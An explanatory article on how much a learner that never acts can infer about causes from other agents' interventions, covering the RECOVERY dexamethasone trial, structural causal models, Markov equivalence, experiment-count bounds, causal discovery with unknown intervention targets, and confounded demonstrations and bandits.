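# Can a learner that never acts acquire a causal model of the world from other agents' interventions?

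## Background: observing, acting and watching others act

A causal world model predicts what would follow from each possible action in a situation, including actions nobody there has taken. People build such models partly by acting, as when a child presses a switch and the light comes on. Many AI systems learn without the opportunity to act, from text, video, driving logs and tables of results, which record what other people did and what happened afterwards. Anyone who reads medical journals is in a similar position. How much a learner can find out about causes this way is a question for statistics and philosophy as well as computer science.

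The RECOVERY trial tested several treatments on patients with COVID-19 in 176 hospitals in the United Kingdom. According to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* (2025), it enrolled 11,303 patients between 19 March and 8 June 2020 and randomly assigned them to one of the treatments or to usual care alone. Of the 2,104 patients assigned to dexamethasone, a steroid, 482 (22.9%) died within 28 days, compared with 1,110 (25.7%) of the 4,321 assigned to usual care. The systematic review *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19* gives an age-adjusted ratio of 0.83 between these rates, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 0.93. A doctor in another country who read these figures learned how dexamethasone affects such patients without having given it to any. The same doctor could already have learned that another drug, hydroxychloroquine, did not help. According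 to *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19*, the investigators Landray and Horby had announced that finding eleven days before the dexamethasone result.

### A graph with three variables

Researchers often state what the doctor learned with a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and some background noise. The smallest useful example has three variables. Let L be how ill a patient is on arrival, A whether the patient gets the drug (1 or 0), and Y whether the patient dies within 28 days. To draw the model, put the three letters at the corners of a triangle and add an arrow from L to A, an arrow from L to Y and an arrow from A to Y. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use this same graph, and in slightly simplified notation its equations are:

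L = f(u)

A = g(L, v)

Y = h(L, A, w)

The letters u, v and w stand for everything the model leaves unexplained. On an ordinary ward, the function g describes the doctors' habits. The doctors are the actors here. An actor is any person, animal or machine whose actions appear in the learner's data, and machine-learning researchers call the actor's rule for choosing actions the behaviour policy.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, writes this as do(A = a) and defines it as replacing the equation for A with A = a while leaving the other equations unchanged. In the causal graph, this removes the arrow from L to A. The definition assumes that h, the mechanism behind the outcome, stays the same whether a doctor chose the drug or someone imposed it. Wang and colleagues warn that this assumption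 can fail, for instance when a treatment changes how patients behave or how staff measure the outcome.

The model now yields an observational distribution, P(Y | A = a), which describes the outcomes seen when a happens to occur, and an interventional distribution, P(Y | do(A = a)), which describes the outcomes when somebody imposes a. The two usually differ when there is a confounder, a variable that influences both the action and the outcome. Illness is a confounder on the ward. Motivation is the confounder in Wang and colleagues' example of a job-training programme, because motivated people enrol more often and would find work more often even without the training. A confounder is hidden if the learner's data omit it.

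In RECOVERY the random draw removed the arrow from L to A in the hospitals themselves, and the published counts allow a check. *Dexamethasone in Patients Hospitalized with COVID-19* breaks them down by the breathing support that patients were receiving when they entered the trial, a fair stand-in for L:

| Breathing support at entry | Share of patients | Died, dexamethasone | Died, usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
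| Ventilator | 15.7% | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen only | 60.4% | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| None | 23.9% | 17.8% | 14.0% |

If L is the only confounder, the effect of imposing a treatment is the average of the death rates in each group, weighted by the size of the groups:

P(Y | do(A = a)) = Σ P(L = l) × P(Y | A = a, L = l), summed over the values l

The formula gives 22.9% for dexamethasone and 25.7% for usual care, the same as the raw rates. Seeing and doing agree, as they should when treatment is assigned at random. If doctors had instead given the drug to every patient on a ventilator and to nobody else, the same death rates would have produced a record in which 29.3% of treated patients and 22.7% of untreated patients died, and the drug would have looked dangerous. The formula could not have corrected this, because the record would have contained no ventilated patients without the drug and no other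 patients with it. The record would have lacked coverage, which is the extent to which data contain each action in each situation. Statisticians also call it positivity or support.

Under Pearl's definition, an effect is identifiable if any two models that satisfy the stated assumptions and generate the same distribution of data also agree on the effect. To show that an effect is not identifiable, it is enough to find two such models that disagree on it. Suppose that the ward's records list A and Y but leave out L. In one model the drug kills people. In another the drug does nothing, and doctors give it only to patients who are close to death. With suitable numbers the two models generate identical records, so collecting more records of the same kind would not distinguish them. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* proves that observational data virtually always leave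 some questions about interventions open. Pearl writes that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption" which observational studies cannot test. In a randomised trial that assumption is about as safe as it can be, because the investigators know how they assigned the drug.

### Whether passive data show only correlation

A passive learner trains only on records of the world and of others' actions, and never chooses an action whose result it then learns from. The doctor in Lima is a passive learner about dexamethasone. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that passive learning can achieve more than is commonly claimed. They begin with a version of the common claim, "Learning from passive observational data only allows learning correlational, not causal, structure," and add that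 critics sometimes cite this as a fundamental limitation of machine learning.

The quoted sentence joins two adjectives that need not go together. "Observational" describes how the actions in the data came about, while "passive" describes the learner's relation to the data. The RECOVERY trial assigned the drug at random, so its figures estimate P(Y | do(A = a)), and they are experimental data even for a reader who took no part in the trial.

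Lansdell (2020), in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*, put a small version of this to the test. Three variables switch on and off over time. In one world the first sets off the second and the second sets off the third; in the other the first sets off both, the third after a longer delay. With the right settings the two worlds look identical to an onlooker. A neural network saw ten steps and had to name the world it was in. From the undisturbed system it could not tell. Lansdell then added random disturbances that switched variables on from outside, with a marker to show the network which ones, and it learned to solve the task within a few thousand trials. So did a network that chose the disturbances itself. (Both got a reward for correct answers, so the watching network was passive about the disturbances and not in every other respect.)

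The reply depends on the record carrying some information about how the actions came about. Take away the sentence about random assignment, and RECOVERY's death counts could have come from doctors' ordinary decisions. Most records of action are in fact records of decisions, and watching somebody act is a good deal less informative than watching somebody experiment. The most useful case is an exogenous intervention, one chosen independently of the hidden causes of the outcome, as by a coin flip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* spells out what it takes for an intervention on X to reveal the effect of X on Y:

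- The intervention alone must determine X.
- It must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- It must not itself result from anything that affects Y by such a route.
- It must leave the other causes of Y as they were.

An experimenter who checks the atmospheric pressure and then sets a barometer's needle to match violates the third condition. The needle still predicts storms but does not cause them, however freely the experimenter moved it. The second condition fails when a patient recovers because of the ritual of taking a pill, whatever the pill contains. RECOVERY was open-label, so doctors and patients knew who was getting the drug, and readers have to assume that this knowledge did not change anyone's chances. The systematic review rated the trial at high risk of bias and the certainty of its evidence on deaths as low, although the assumption seems mild when the outcome is death.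 The doctor in Lima may share those doubts but cannot rerun the trial with a placebo.

### Three senses of "never acts"

The phrase "never acts" can refer to a system's training, its use or the source of its training signal, and a system can be inactive in one of these respects and active in another.

If a system chooses no actions during training, what it can learn about causes depends on which actions its records contain and how the actors chose them. The system may still act later, which changes the answer considerably. Lampinen and colleagues trained a network to imitate an expert that worked on systems of five variables. The expert intervened on each variable in turn, then chose the intervention that would raise a target variable the most. Variable D never influenced variable E in the training systems, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network intervene for itself in new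 systems where D was the main influence on E, and it earned close to the maximum reward. The network had learned from the records how to discover causal links, and it applied this method to a link that the records never contained. A follow-up experiment showed that the network had to intervene in the new systems, because observing them was not enough.

A system that only answers questions does not act while in use, but it may have learned by acting. For example, engineers can train a robot by trial and error and then use its world model as a simulator. The system keeps what it has already learned, but when it meets something unfamiliar, it can rely only on that knowledge and what it observes, which were not enough in Lampinen and colleagues' test.

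A model that takes no actions can still be trained on the effects of its outputs. Suppose a company publishes traffic forecasts, drivers avoid the roads marked as busy, and the company retrains its model every week on the resulting traffic. The model doesn't control any cars or choose any experiments, but its past forecasts affect its training data. Training is consequence-invariant when no update depends on what the model's deployed outputs bring about, so this weekly retraining is not consequence-invariant. A company that switched to consequence-invariant training would lose feedback on the effects of its own forecasts. The model would lose little of what it could learn from other people's interventions, since records of road closures and new speed limits would still be available. Consequence-invariance matters more for safety, because a process that rewards forecasts for coming true may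 also reward self-fulfilling forecasts.

### Intelligent trees and the agency theory of causation

Philosophers have asked whether a being that cannot act could have the idea of a cause at all. In *Bringing About the Past*, Dummett (1964) imagined people who were "not agents at all", each of them "a kind of intelligent tree". He was inclined to think that they could have some concept of cause, though a different one from ours, but he held that human beings arrive at causal beliefs only by starting from their own voluntary actions. His argument was about the direction of time, and his trees watch only plants and inanimate objects, so they have no experiments to read about. Menzies and Price (1993) gave agency a larger role. On their theory, A causes B just in case bringing about A would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about B, and people get the notion of bringing something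 about from doing it. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, compares this to teaching experience, which nobody acquires by sitting in on lessons. James Woodward replies, in a passage Price quotes, that there is "nothing logically special about human action or agency". An event counts as an intervention because of its causal characteristics, so a natural process with the right history qualifies as well as a human act. Lansdell gives the example of a broom that falls against a light switch. Somebody who sees the light come on can infer what the switch does.

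Price still maintains the point about agency. In Price's *The practical arrow* the observers are angels who sit on the shoulders of people in Berlin and never choose anything. An angel can ask what will happen if its human walks across a sandy beach, and can take that human's choice of doughnut as a sign that she grew up in the city. But the human cannot choose the doughnut in order to have grown up there. This difference between a spectator's view and an agent's is real, and it resembles the difference between P(Y | A = a) and P(Y | do(A = a)). But an observer with the right records can also work out P(Y | do(A = a)), whether or not it has any sense of being in control. In another of Lansdell's experiments, a network watched for twenty steps while a box bounced at random among three buttons, one of which opened a door. It then had ten steps to get out, too few to try the buttons one by one.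 After about 200,000 rounds of training, it went to the correct button and then to the door in a high proportion of trials.

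## What other people's experiments reveal

A passive learner still has to work out which causal graph produced its records, even when the interventions in them are exogenous and the experimenters have reported what they changed. Without the interventions, it often could not identify the graph.

### Graphs that observation cannot separate

Two systems each have three switches that can be on or off. In the first, V1 is set at random like a fair coin, V2 copies V1 nine times out of ten, and V3 copies V2 nine times out of ten, so the graph is a chain, V1→V2→V3. In the second, V2 is set at random in the same way, and V1 and V3 each copy V2 nine times out of ten, so the graph is a fork, V1←V2→V3. In both systems, V1 and V3 agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and V1 gives no further information about V3 once V2 is known. Because each combination of settings occurs as often in one system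 as in the other, an onlooker who only recorded the settings could not tell the systems apart, however long they watched.

When somebody switches V1 on by hand, V3 comes on 82% of the time in the chain but 50% of the time in the fork, because V1 has no influence on anything in the fork. An observer who sees this intervention repeated often enough to estimate the frequency can tell the two systems apart.

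Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, used Bayes' rule to explain why observation can't distinguish the chain, V1→V2→V3, from the fork, V1←V2→V3. P(V1) × P(V2 | V1) and P(V2) × P(V1 | V2) both give the probability of the same pair of values, so for any probabilities assigned to the chain, some set of probabilities for the fork produces the same frequencies. The reversed chain, V1←V2←V3, can also match them, but the collider, V1→V2←V3, cannot. In a collider, V1 and V3 are unrelated in general but become related among cases with the same V2, and this pattern is visible from observation alone. For example, an empty tank and a flat battery are unrelated, but if a car won't start and its tank is full, a flat battery becomes more likely.

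A Markov equivalence class is the set of graphs that imply the same independencies among the variables. Verma and Pearl showed that two graphs belong to the same class exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same v-structures. A v-structure consists of two unlinked variables with arrows into the same third variable. *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) also credits Frydenberg with the theorem. Software that searches observational data for causes often returns a whole class of graphs. Zheng, Verma and colleagues warn in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) that users easily read more into such output than it contains.

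The same rule covers interventions. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) treats each experiment as an extra variable, with an arrow into whatever the experimenter changed, and then compares links and v-structures as before. An experiment on V1 creates a v-structure in the fork, where the new arrow meets the arrow from V2, but none in the chain. It creates the same v-structure in the reversed chain, so however many experiments are run on V1, they can't separate the fork from the reversed chain. An experiment on V2 would separate all three graphs, because only V3 responds in the chain, only V1 in the reversed chain, and both in the fork. A learner that never acts can't run that experiment and has to rely on another agent doing so.

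The choice of experiment matters more as graphs grow. In *Exact Bayesian structure learning from uncertain interventions*, Eaton and Murphy report that there are 25 possible graphs on three variables and 29,281 on five. In their five-variable example, observation leaves four possible graphs. Experiments on variable B then eliminate one of the four, while experiments on variable A eliminate all but the true graph.

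### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard proved a general result of this kind, the causal hierarchy theorem, in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They distinguish three layers of questions. Seeing covers P(Y | A = a), doing covers P(Y | do(A = a)), and imagining covers what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently. If a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models, then with probability 1, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some question at the next layer open.

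Whatever the true model, another model matches all of its observations but predicts a different effect for some intervention. When the variables depend on one another, one way to build such a model is to have a single hidden variable drive all of them. Ibeling and Icard (2021) reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*. They concluded that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, meaning one that is topologically negligible.

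The theorem is less damaging to a passive learner than it sounds, because it limits what any learner can infer from a given kind of data. Bareinboim and colleagues caution in a footnote that it is not a general impossibility result. Observational data combined with assumptions can still identify a causal effect, as in the adjustment formula, and data from a randomised trial such as RECOVERY are already interventional.

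The step from doing to imagining is harder, because even perfect experiments don't determine what would have happened otherwise. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a trial in which half of the treated patients survive and so do half of the untreated. The treatment may do nothing, or there may be two equally common types of patient, one that survives only with the treatment and one that survives only without it. Both possibilities produce the same trial results, however many patients enrol. But if a patient took the treatment and died, the probability that she would have survived without it is 0 if the treatment does nothing and 1 if there are two types of patient.

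RECOVERY has the same gap. On the trial's raw figures, dexamethasone prevented a net 28 or so deaths per 1,000 patients. It might have saved 28 people and killed nobody, or saved 100 and killed 72. Assuming that the steroid never kills would settle the numbers, but among patients who needed no breathing support, those given the drug died at a higher rate than those who weren't, which makes the assumption harder to accept. The investigators who ran the trial can't tell from its results how many patients the drug saved or killed any better than a doctor who read about it can.

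### How many experiments it takes

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, asked how many experiments are enough to recover a whole causal graph on N variables. They assumed favourable conditions: no hidden common causes, no feedback loops, no selection bias, and enough data to settle every question about statistical independence. If each experiment randomises one variable, N − 1 experiments are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables at once, independently of one another, the number drops to log₂(N) + 1, rounded down.

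Suppose an experimenter randomises a variable P and leaves another variable, Q, alone. If the two still vary together whatever else the analyst holds fixed, P is a direct cause of Q. If they don't, either Q causes P or the two have no direct link. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because randomising P removes every other influence on it, but a second experiment that randomises only Q, or leaves both alone, can. An experiment that randomises both gives no information about the link between them.

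A good design therefore splits every pair at least once, randomising one member and only observing the other. With eight variables, three experiments can do this:

| Run | Randomised | Only observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | V1, V2, V3, V4 | V5, V6, V7, V8 |
| 2 | V1, V2, V5, V6 | V3, V4, V7, V8 |
| 3 | V1, V3, V5, V7 | V2, V4, V6, V8 |
| 4 | none | all eight |

The fourth run is needed because the first three all randomise V1, so they would reveal any arrow out of V1 but never an arrow into it. Observing the system once without intervening can reveal those. The total is four runs, compared with seven if the experimenters can randomise only one variable at a time, or five if they can randomise two, by Eberhardt and colleagues' formula. For 1,024 variables, randomising one at a time takes 1,023 experiments, and randomising any number at once takes 11.

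These bounds count experiments, regardless of who carries them out. The design in the table is fixed in advance. For experiments on single variables, choosing each one based on the previous result does not improve the worst case either, though it may help considerably on typical graphs. A passive learner with write-ups of all four experiments could therefore draw the whole graph. In practice, experimenters have their own purposes and may not run the experiments the learner needs. If a thousand trials all randomise the same drug, they count as only one experiment for drawing the graph.

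### When nobody reports the target

Experimenters do not always know what they changed. Gene-editing tools cut the genome in unintended places, and a chemical added to cells may act on several proteins. Eaton and Murphy describe such an intervention as a "fat hand" that touches many variables. They add the intervention to the graph as a variable, forbid any arrows into it, and learn its outgoing arrows together with the rest of the graph. On simulated data from their five-variable example, the graph was more uncertain when the targets were unknown, but the uncertainty shrank as the data grew.

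Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016), in *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, turned a similar idea into a general method. The analyst pools the data from all the experiments, adds a column for each experiment to mark the rows that came from it, and runs an existing discovery algorithm on the enlarged table. This requires the assumption that nothing in the system influenced which experiment a row belongs to. A hospital that changed its treatment because its patients were getting sicker would violate this assumption.

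In one important case, a learner loses nothing by not being told an experiment's targets, the variables it intervenes on. In *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets*, Squires, Wang and Uhler (2019) proved that the data can identify the targets and leave the same class of possible causal graphs as if the experimenters had reported the targets. The proof assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that some data were collected without intervention. It also assumes that when an experiment changes how a variable behaves, the change shows up in that variable's distribution whichever other variables the analyst conditions on.

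The three switches illustrate their algorithm. Suppose the true graph is the chain, and the learner has a second batch of records in which V1 was on 90% of the time, V2 82% and V3 about 76%. The learner isn't told why the switches were on at these rates.

1. Put the variables in any order, say V3, V2, V1. Using the ordinary records, draw an arrow from an earlier variable to a later one wherever the two remain dependent given the other variables that precede the later one. This gives the reversed chain.
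2. For each variable, compare how it depends on its parents in the ordinary records and in the new batch. Count the variables for which this has changed.
3. Add that count to the number of arrows to get a score.
4. Reverse arrows to reach another graph that fits the ordinary records, and move there if the score falls. Stop when no such move lowers it.

| Graph | Arrows | Variables whose behaviour must have changed | Score |
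|---|---|---|---|
| V1←V2←V3 | 2 | V1, V2, V3 | 5 |
| V1←V2→V3 | 2 | V1, V2 | 4 |
| V1→V2→V3 | 2 | V1 | 3 |

In the chain, a single change to V1 explains the data, since V2 still copies V1 nine times out of ten and V3 still copies V2. The fork would require two changes, because V2 would have to turn on more often without any change in another variable, and V1 would have to depend on V2 in a different way. The algorithm therefore selects the chain and identifies V1 as the target.

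The condition about visible changes is necessary. Squires and colleagues give a two-variable case in which an experiment halves the influence of X1 on X2 and adds just enough noise to keep the spread of X2 the same. A model in which X2 causes X1, and the experiment altered X1, yields exactly the same two batches of data. Knowing that the experimenter had changed X2 would rule that model out. Such exact coincidences have probability zero in the linear models that Squires and colleagues consider, but near-coincidences can mislead anyone with a limited sample.

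In simulations with 20 variables and five experiments, each with up to three unlisted targets, the algorithm beat its rivals. An older method that took the list of targets on trust got much worse as the unlisted targets multiplied. On measurements of proteins in human immune cells, the new algorithm did about as well without any list of targets as with one. That is encouraging but not a severe test, because the biologists had designed those experiments to avoid side effects. (In another analysis of protein data, Eaton and Murphy, in *Belief net structure learning from uncertain interventions*, did get a better fit by learning the targets.)

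Jaber, Kocaoglu and colleagues, in *Causal Discovery from Soft Interventions with Unknown Targets*, showed that when there are hidden confounders, not knowing the targets usually leaves a larger class of possible graphs, and never a smaller one. In their example, X causes Y, a hidden variable influences both, and somebody intervenes on X. The resulting data also fit a graph in which Y causes X and somebody intervened on both. More data of the same kind cannot rule out this alternative, but a lab report stating that the experimenter intervened only on X can, because Y changed and under the alternative it should not have. *SCOUT* (Turkoglu, Sethuraman and Fekri, 2026) addresses unknown targets in systems with feedback loops, which most earlier methods exclude.

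### Looking for predictions that stay the same

A learner may need to know only the causes of one outcome rather than the whole graph. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, rely on the fact that an outcome's relation to its direct causes stays the same when people interfere elsewhere in the system. Their method tests, for every set of candidate causes, whether the outcome depends on that set in the same way in every batch of data. It rejects the sets that fail and identifies as causes only the variables that appear in all the remaining sets. The learner does not need to know what anybody changed, but it must assume that nobody intervened on the outcome itself and, in the basic version, that no hidden variable confounds it.

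When we apply this method to the switches, with V3 as the outcome, the empty set fails because V3 was on 50% of the time in the ordinary records and 76% in the new batch. V1 alone passes, because V3 still agrees with it 82% of the time. V2 alone also passes, as do V1 and V2 together. No variable is in all three surviving sets, so the method identifies no cause. If we add a third batch, in which V2 copied V1 only six times out of ten, the agreement between V1 and V3 falls to 58% and V1 alone fails. V2 is in both remaining sets, so the method correctly identifies it as the cause.

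Squires and colleagues' algorithm identified the chain after a single altered batch. Peters and colleagues' method needed a second because it does not assume that changes are always visible. However, it tends to return no answer when the data are inadequate, and its users can set the risk of identifying a false cause in advance. This seems a good tradeoff for a learner that cannot run a follow-up experiment to check its conclusions.

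Peters and colleagues illustrate the idea with records of gene knockouts in yeast. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied much more in the knockout data than in the ordinary data, even though nobody had knocked it out. Once they accounted for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, they could no longer detect a difference. YPL273W is therefore a plausible cause, but other sets of genes might pass the same test.

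### When the variables themselves are hidden

All these methods start from a table with a column for each variable. Video consists of pixels, so a learner that watches it has to find the variables before it can work out which ones cause which. Researchers call this problem causal representation learning.

A room with two lamps and two light sensors shows what interventions add. The lamps flicker independently, and each sensor picks up a mixture of both. The learner sees only the sensor readings. If the flickers are equally strong and follow a bell curve, the sum and difference of the two brightnesses also vary independently and follow bell curves. A model built on the sum and difference then fits the readings exactly as well as one built on the lamps, so the learner cannot find out which is right by watching longer.

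Suppose next that somebody makes one lamp flicker more strongly and leaves the other alone. The extra movement in the readings has a fixed ratio, such as two units on the left sensor for every unit on the right. If the vector g holds the two sensors' responses to that lamp, the covariance matrix of the readings changes by a multiple of ggᵀ, from which the learner can recover the direction of g but not its length or sign. The learner can find the other lamp's ratio from a similar disturbance, then use both ratios to separate the lamps.

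It recovers them only up to a relabelling. The learner cannot tell from the readings which lamp is number one, what unit its brightness is measured in, or whether a higher value means brighter or dimmer. If the sensors respond non-linearly, each recovered variable may also be a stretched version of the real one, unless the learner can assume more about the sensors. If the hidden variables also influence one another, the theorems typically require at least one experiment on each of them.

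Relabelling does little harm to predictions about the sensors, but it matters when the learner has to connect its variables to words. Zheng and colleagues discuss an algorithm that found hidden variables behind the answers to a 50-item personality questionnaire with nearly 20,000 complete responses. Such a variable might correspond to extraversion, blend several groups of questions, or reflect a habit of ticking the same box. Nobody had intervened on anyone's personality, and Zheng and colleagues leave naming the variables to people who know the field.

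## When the actor has hidden reasons

The methods for drawing a causal graph from other people's experiments work because the experimenters did not choose their interventions in response to anything that also affects the outcome. Doctors, drivers and shopkeepers usually do, because they act on what they notice, and they often record the action without the reason. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) gives the example of medical records from doctors who relied on early warning signs or clinical intuition that they never wrote down. A learner that treats such records as a list of experiments will mistake the effects of whatever the doctors noticed for effects of the treatment.

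### A drug that helps and looks harmful

Suppose a ward has 1,000 patients, half severely ill and half mildly ill. The doctors can tell which are which, but nobody records it. The doctors give a drug to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. Severely ill patients recover 50% of the time with the drug and 20% without it. Mildly ill patients recover 90% of the time with it and 80% without it.

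| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 450 | 225 (50%) | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| Mild | 50 | 45 (90%) | 450 | 360 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 270 (54%) | 500 | 370 (74%) |

A passive learner sees only the bottom row, with 54% recovery among treated patients and 74% among untreated ones. Yet the drug helps both severe and mild cases. If all 1,000 patients received it, 250 severe cases and 450 mild ones would recover, or 70%. If none received it, 100 severe cases and 400 mild ones would recover, or 50%. With Y = 1 for recovery, P(Y = 1 | A = 1) is 0.54 and P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) is 0.70.

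The drug raises recovery by 20 percentage points but appears to lower it by 20, because nine in ten treated patients were severely ill, compared with one in ten untreated patients.

On a second ward, the doctors toss a coin to decide who gets the drug, and the drug does cut the recovery rate from 74% to 54%. This ward's records look exactly like the first ward's, so the drug's effect can't be identified from the bottom row, nor can whether the drug helps or harms.

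The learner can still bound the recovery rate under each treatment by filling in the missing outcomes with their most extreme values, a method that *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) credits to the economist Charles Manski, who used it in 1990. Of the 1,000 patients, 270 took the drug and recovered. Between none and all of the 500 untreated patients might have recovered had they taken it, so treating everyone would produce between 270 and 770 recoveries, a rate in the interval [0.27, 0.77]. By the same reasoning, withholding the drug from everyone gives [0.37, 0.87], since 370 patients recovered without it and between none and all of the 500 treated patients might have.

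The drug's effect then lies between −60 points (0.27 − 0.87) and +40 points (0.77 − 0.37). Without records it could have been anything from −100 to +100, so the records have halved the range. They can't narrow it further, because the width of these bounds always equals the full range of the outcome, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows. For a yes-or-no outcome the interval always includes zero, so it is never possible to tell from such records alone whether a drug helps.

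### When seeing equals doing

Let Y(1) be whether a given patient would recover with the drug, and Y(0) whether the same patient would recover without it. Let H stand for everything the learner's data contain about the situation before the action. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, gives the usual three conditions under which P(Y | A = a, H) equals P(Y | do(A = a), H):

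- Consistency: anyone who received a has the outcome Y(a). This can fail if "the drug" in the records covers two different doses.
- Exchangeability: among cases with the same H, Y(a) is independent of A. The people who got the drug and the people who did not would have fared alike under the same treatment.
- Positivity, or coverage: every action the learner asks about has some chance of occurring at every H it asks about.

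Exchangeability lets the learner look only at people who received a. Consistency lets it read their recorded outcomes as Y(a), and positivity guarantees that such people exist.

Exchangeability fails badly on the ward. Of the 500 treated patients, 130 (26%) would have recovered without the drug, compared with 370 (74%) of the untreated patients. Among patients of equal severity the difference disappears, so exchangeability would hold if H included severity. The learner cannot check exchangeability from the records, because they don't show what would have happened to the treated patients without the drug.

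Yu studies robot controllers that learn from demonstrations, and proves that demonstrations can fail to determine an action's effect for two separate reasons. The demonstrator may never have tried the action, or may have chosen it because of something missing from the data. To prove that the second reason is enough on its own, Yu uses a coin, Z, that only the demonstrator sees. The coin comes up 0 or 1, and the demonstrator sets A = Z. In one world the outcome copies the action (Y = A), and in another it copies the coin (Y = Z). In both worlds, half the records have action 0 with outcome 0 and half have action 1 with outcome 1, so the data cover both actions well but don't distinguish the two worlds. If somebody sets A = 1 without looking at the coin, Y is always 1 in the first world but only half the time in the second.

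A learner that must eventually choose an action incurs regret because of this ignorance. Regret is the difference between the best average reward available and the average reward of the learner's choice. Yu's example has two worlds, M+ and M−, in which the demonstrator always takes action 0 and receives 1/2. Action 1 would yield 1 in M+ and 0 in M−.

1. The demonstrations are identical in the two worlds, so any learner that has only these must choose action 1 with the same probability, p, in both.
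2. In M+ the best payoff is 1 and the learner averages p + (1 − p)/2, so its regret is (1 − p)/2.
3. In M− the best payoff is 1/2 and the learner averages (1 − p)/2, so its regret is p/2.
4. The larger of these two regrets is at least 1/4, and it equals 1/4 only when p = 1/2.

A learner that imitates the demonstrator has p = 0 and a worst-case regret of 1/2. A learner that tries action 1 once finds out which world it is in, and its regret can be zero from then on.

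That example depends on an action nobody tried, but hidden reasons can cause the same kind of loss. Suppose a learner can't tell whether it is advising the ward with the observant doctors or the one with the coin-tossing doctors. If it recommends the drug with probability p, it loses an expected 0.2 × (1 − p) recoveries per patient on the ward where the drug helps and 0.2 × p on the ward where it harms. Whatever the value of p, it risks losing at least 10 recoveries per 100 patients, and if it takes the records at face value and always withholds the drug, it risks losing 20. Recovery depends partly on chance, so the learner could not tell the wards apart by seeing one patient treated. A randomised trial with 50 patients in each arm would favour the right choice about 98% of the time.

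The learner still does not have to act. Yu defines an interventional learner as one that receives the outcomes of specified interventions, whoever carried them out, so a passive learner that reads the report of the trial qualifies.

### Intention as evidence

An actor may have evidence that an onlooker lacks. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a casino with two slot machines. Its managers have noticed that a gambler's choice of machine depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the lights are blinking, though the gamblers are unaware of this. The machines can detect drunkenness and adjust their payouts. The four situations below are equally common.

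| Gambler | Lights | Machine the gambler is drawn to | Chance of winning on it | Chance of winning on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | Off | 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk | Blinking | 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who choose their own machine win 15% of the time on either one. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so state inspectors recruit gamblers from the floor and assign each to a machine at random. Half of them get the machine they would have chosen and half get the other, and they win 30% of the time on either one. The casino passes the inspection even though its ordinary customers win half as often as the law requires.

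Neither set of figures favours either machine. But gamblers can use their own intentions as evidence. A gambler about to play machine 1 is either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking, and machine 2 pays better in both situations. Gamblers who always do the opposite of what they intended win 45% of the time, without needing to know what causes their intentions. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl therefore propose choosing the action a that maximises E(Y(a) | X = x), where x is the action the agent was about to take.

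They tested the rule in simulations of 1,000 plays. Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each machine with the probability that it is the best, finished about 150 wins behind a player who could see the lights and knew who was drunk. A version that also took the player's intention into account finished about 11 behind, and a third version that also started with the figures from the casino floor finished about one behind. Those figures had been useless for choosing a machine, but once the player knew its own intention, they showed what following that intention would earn, so the player only had to test the alternative.

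In another simulated casino, gamblers who choose freely win more often on machine 1 (40% against 15%), but gamblers assigned a machine at random win slightly more often on machine 2 (37.5% against 35%). The best policy is again to play the machine one did not intend to play, which wins 45% of the time on average. Thompson sampling fell about 84 wins short of that policy. The version that used intentions fell 13 short, and the version that also used the win rates from the casino floor fell 5 short.

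A bystander who knows the win rates for both free and random choices can advise every gambler to switch machines. Free choices win 15% of the time and random ones 30%. A random choice matches the gambler's intention half the time, so 0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q, where q is the win rate on the machine the gambler did not intend to play. This gives q = 0.45. The same calculation for the hospital ward, using the 54% in the records and the 70% from a trial, shows that 86% of the patients whom the doctors left untreated would have recovered with the drug. But the bystander can't pick a machine for a gambler whose intention it does not know. If it played for itself, neither drink nor lights would influence its choice, so its own inclinations would not help it choose and it would win 30% of the time.

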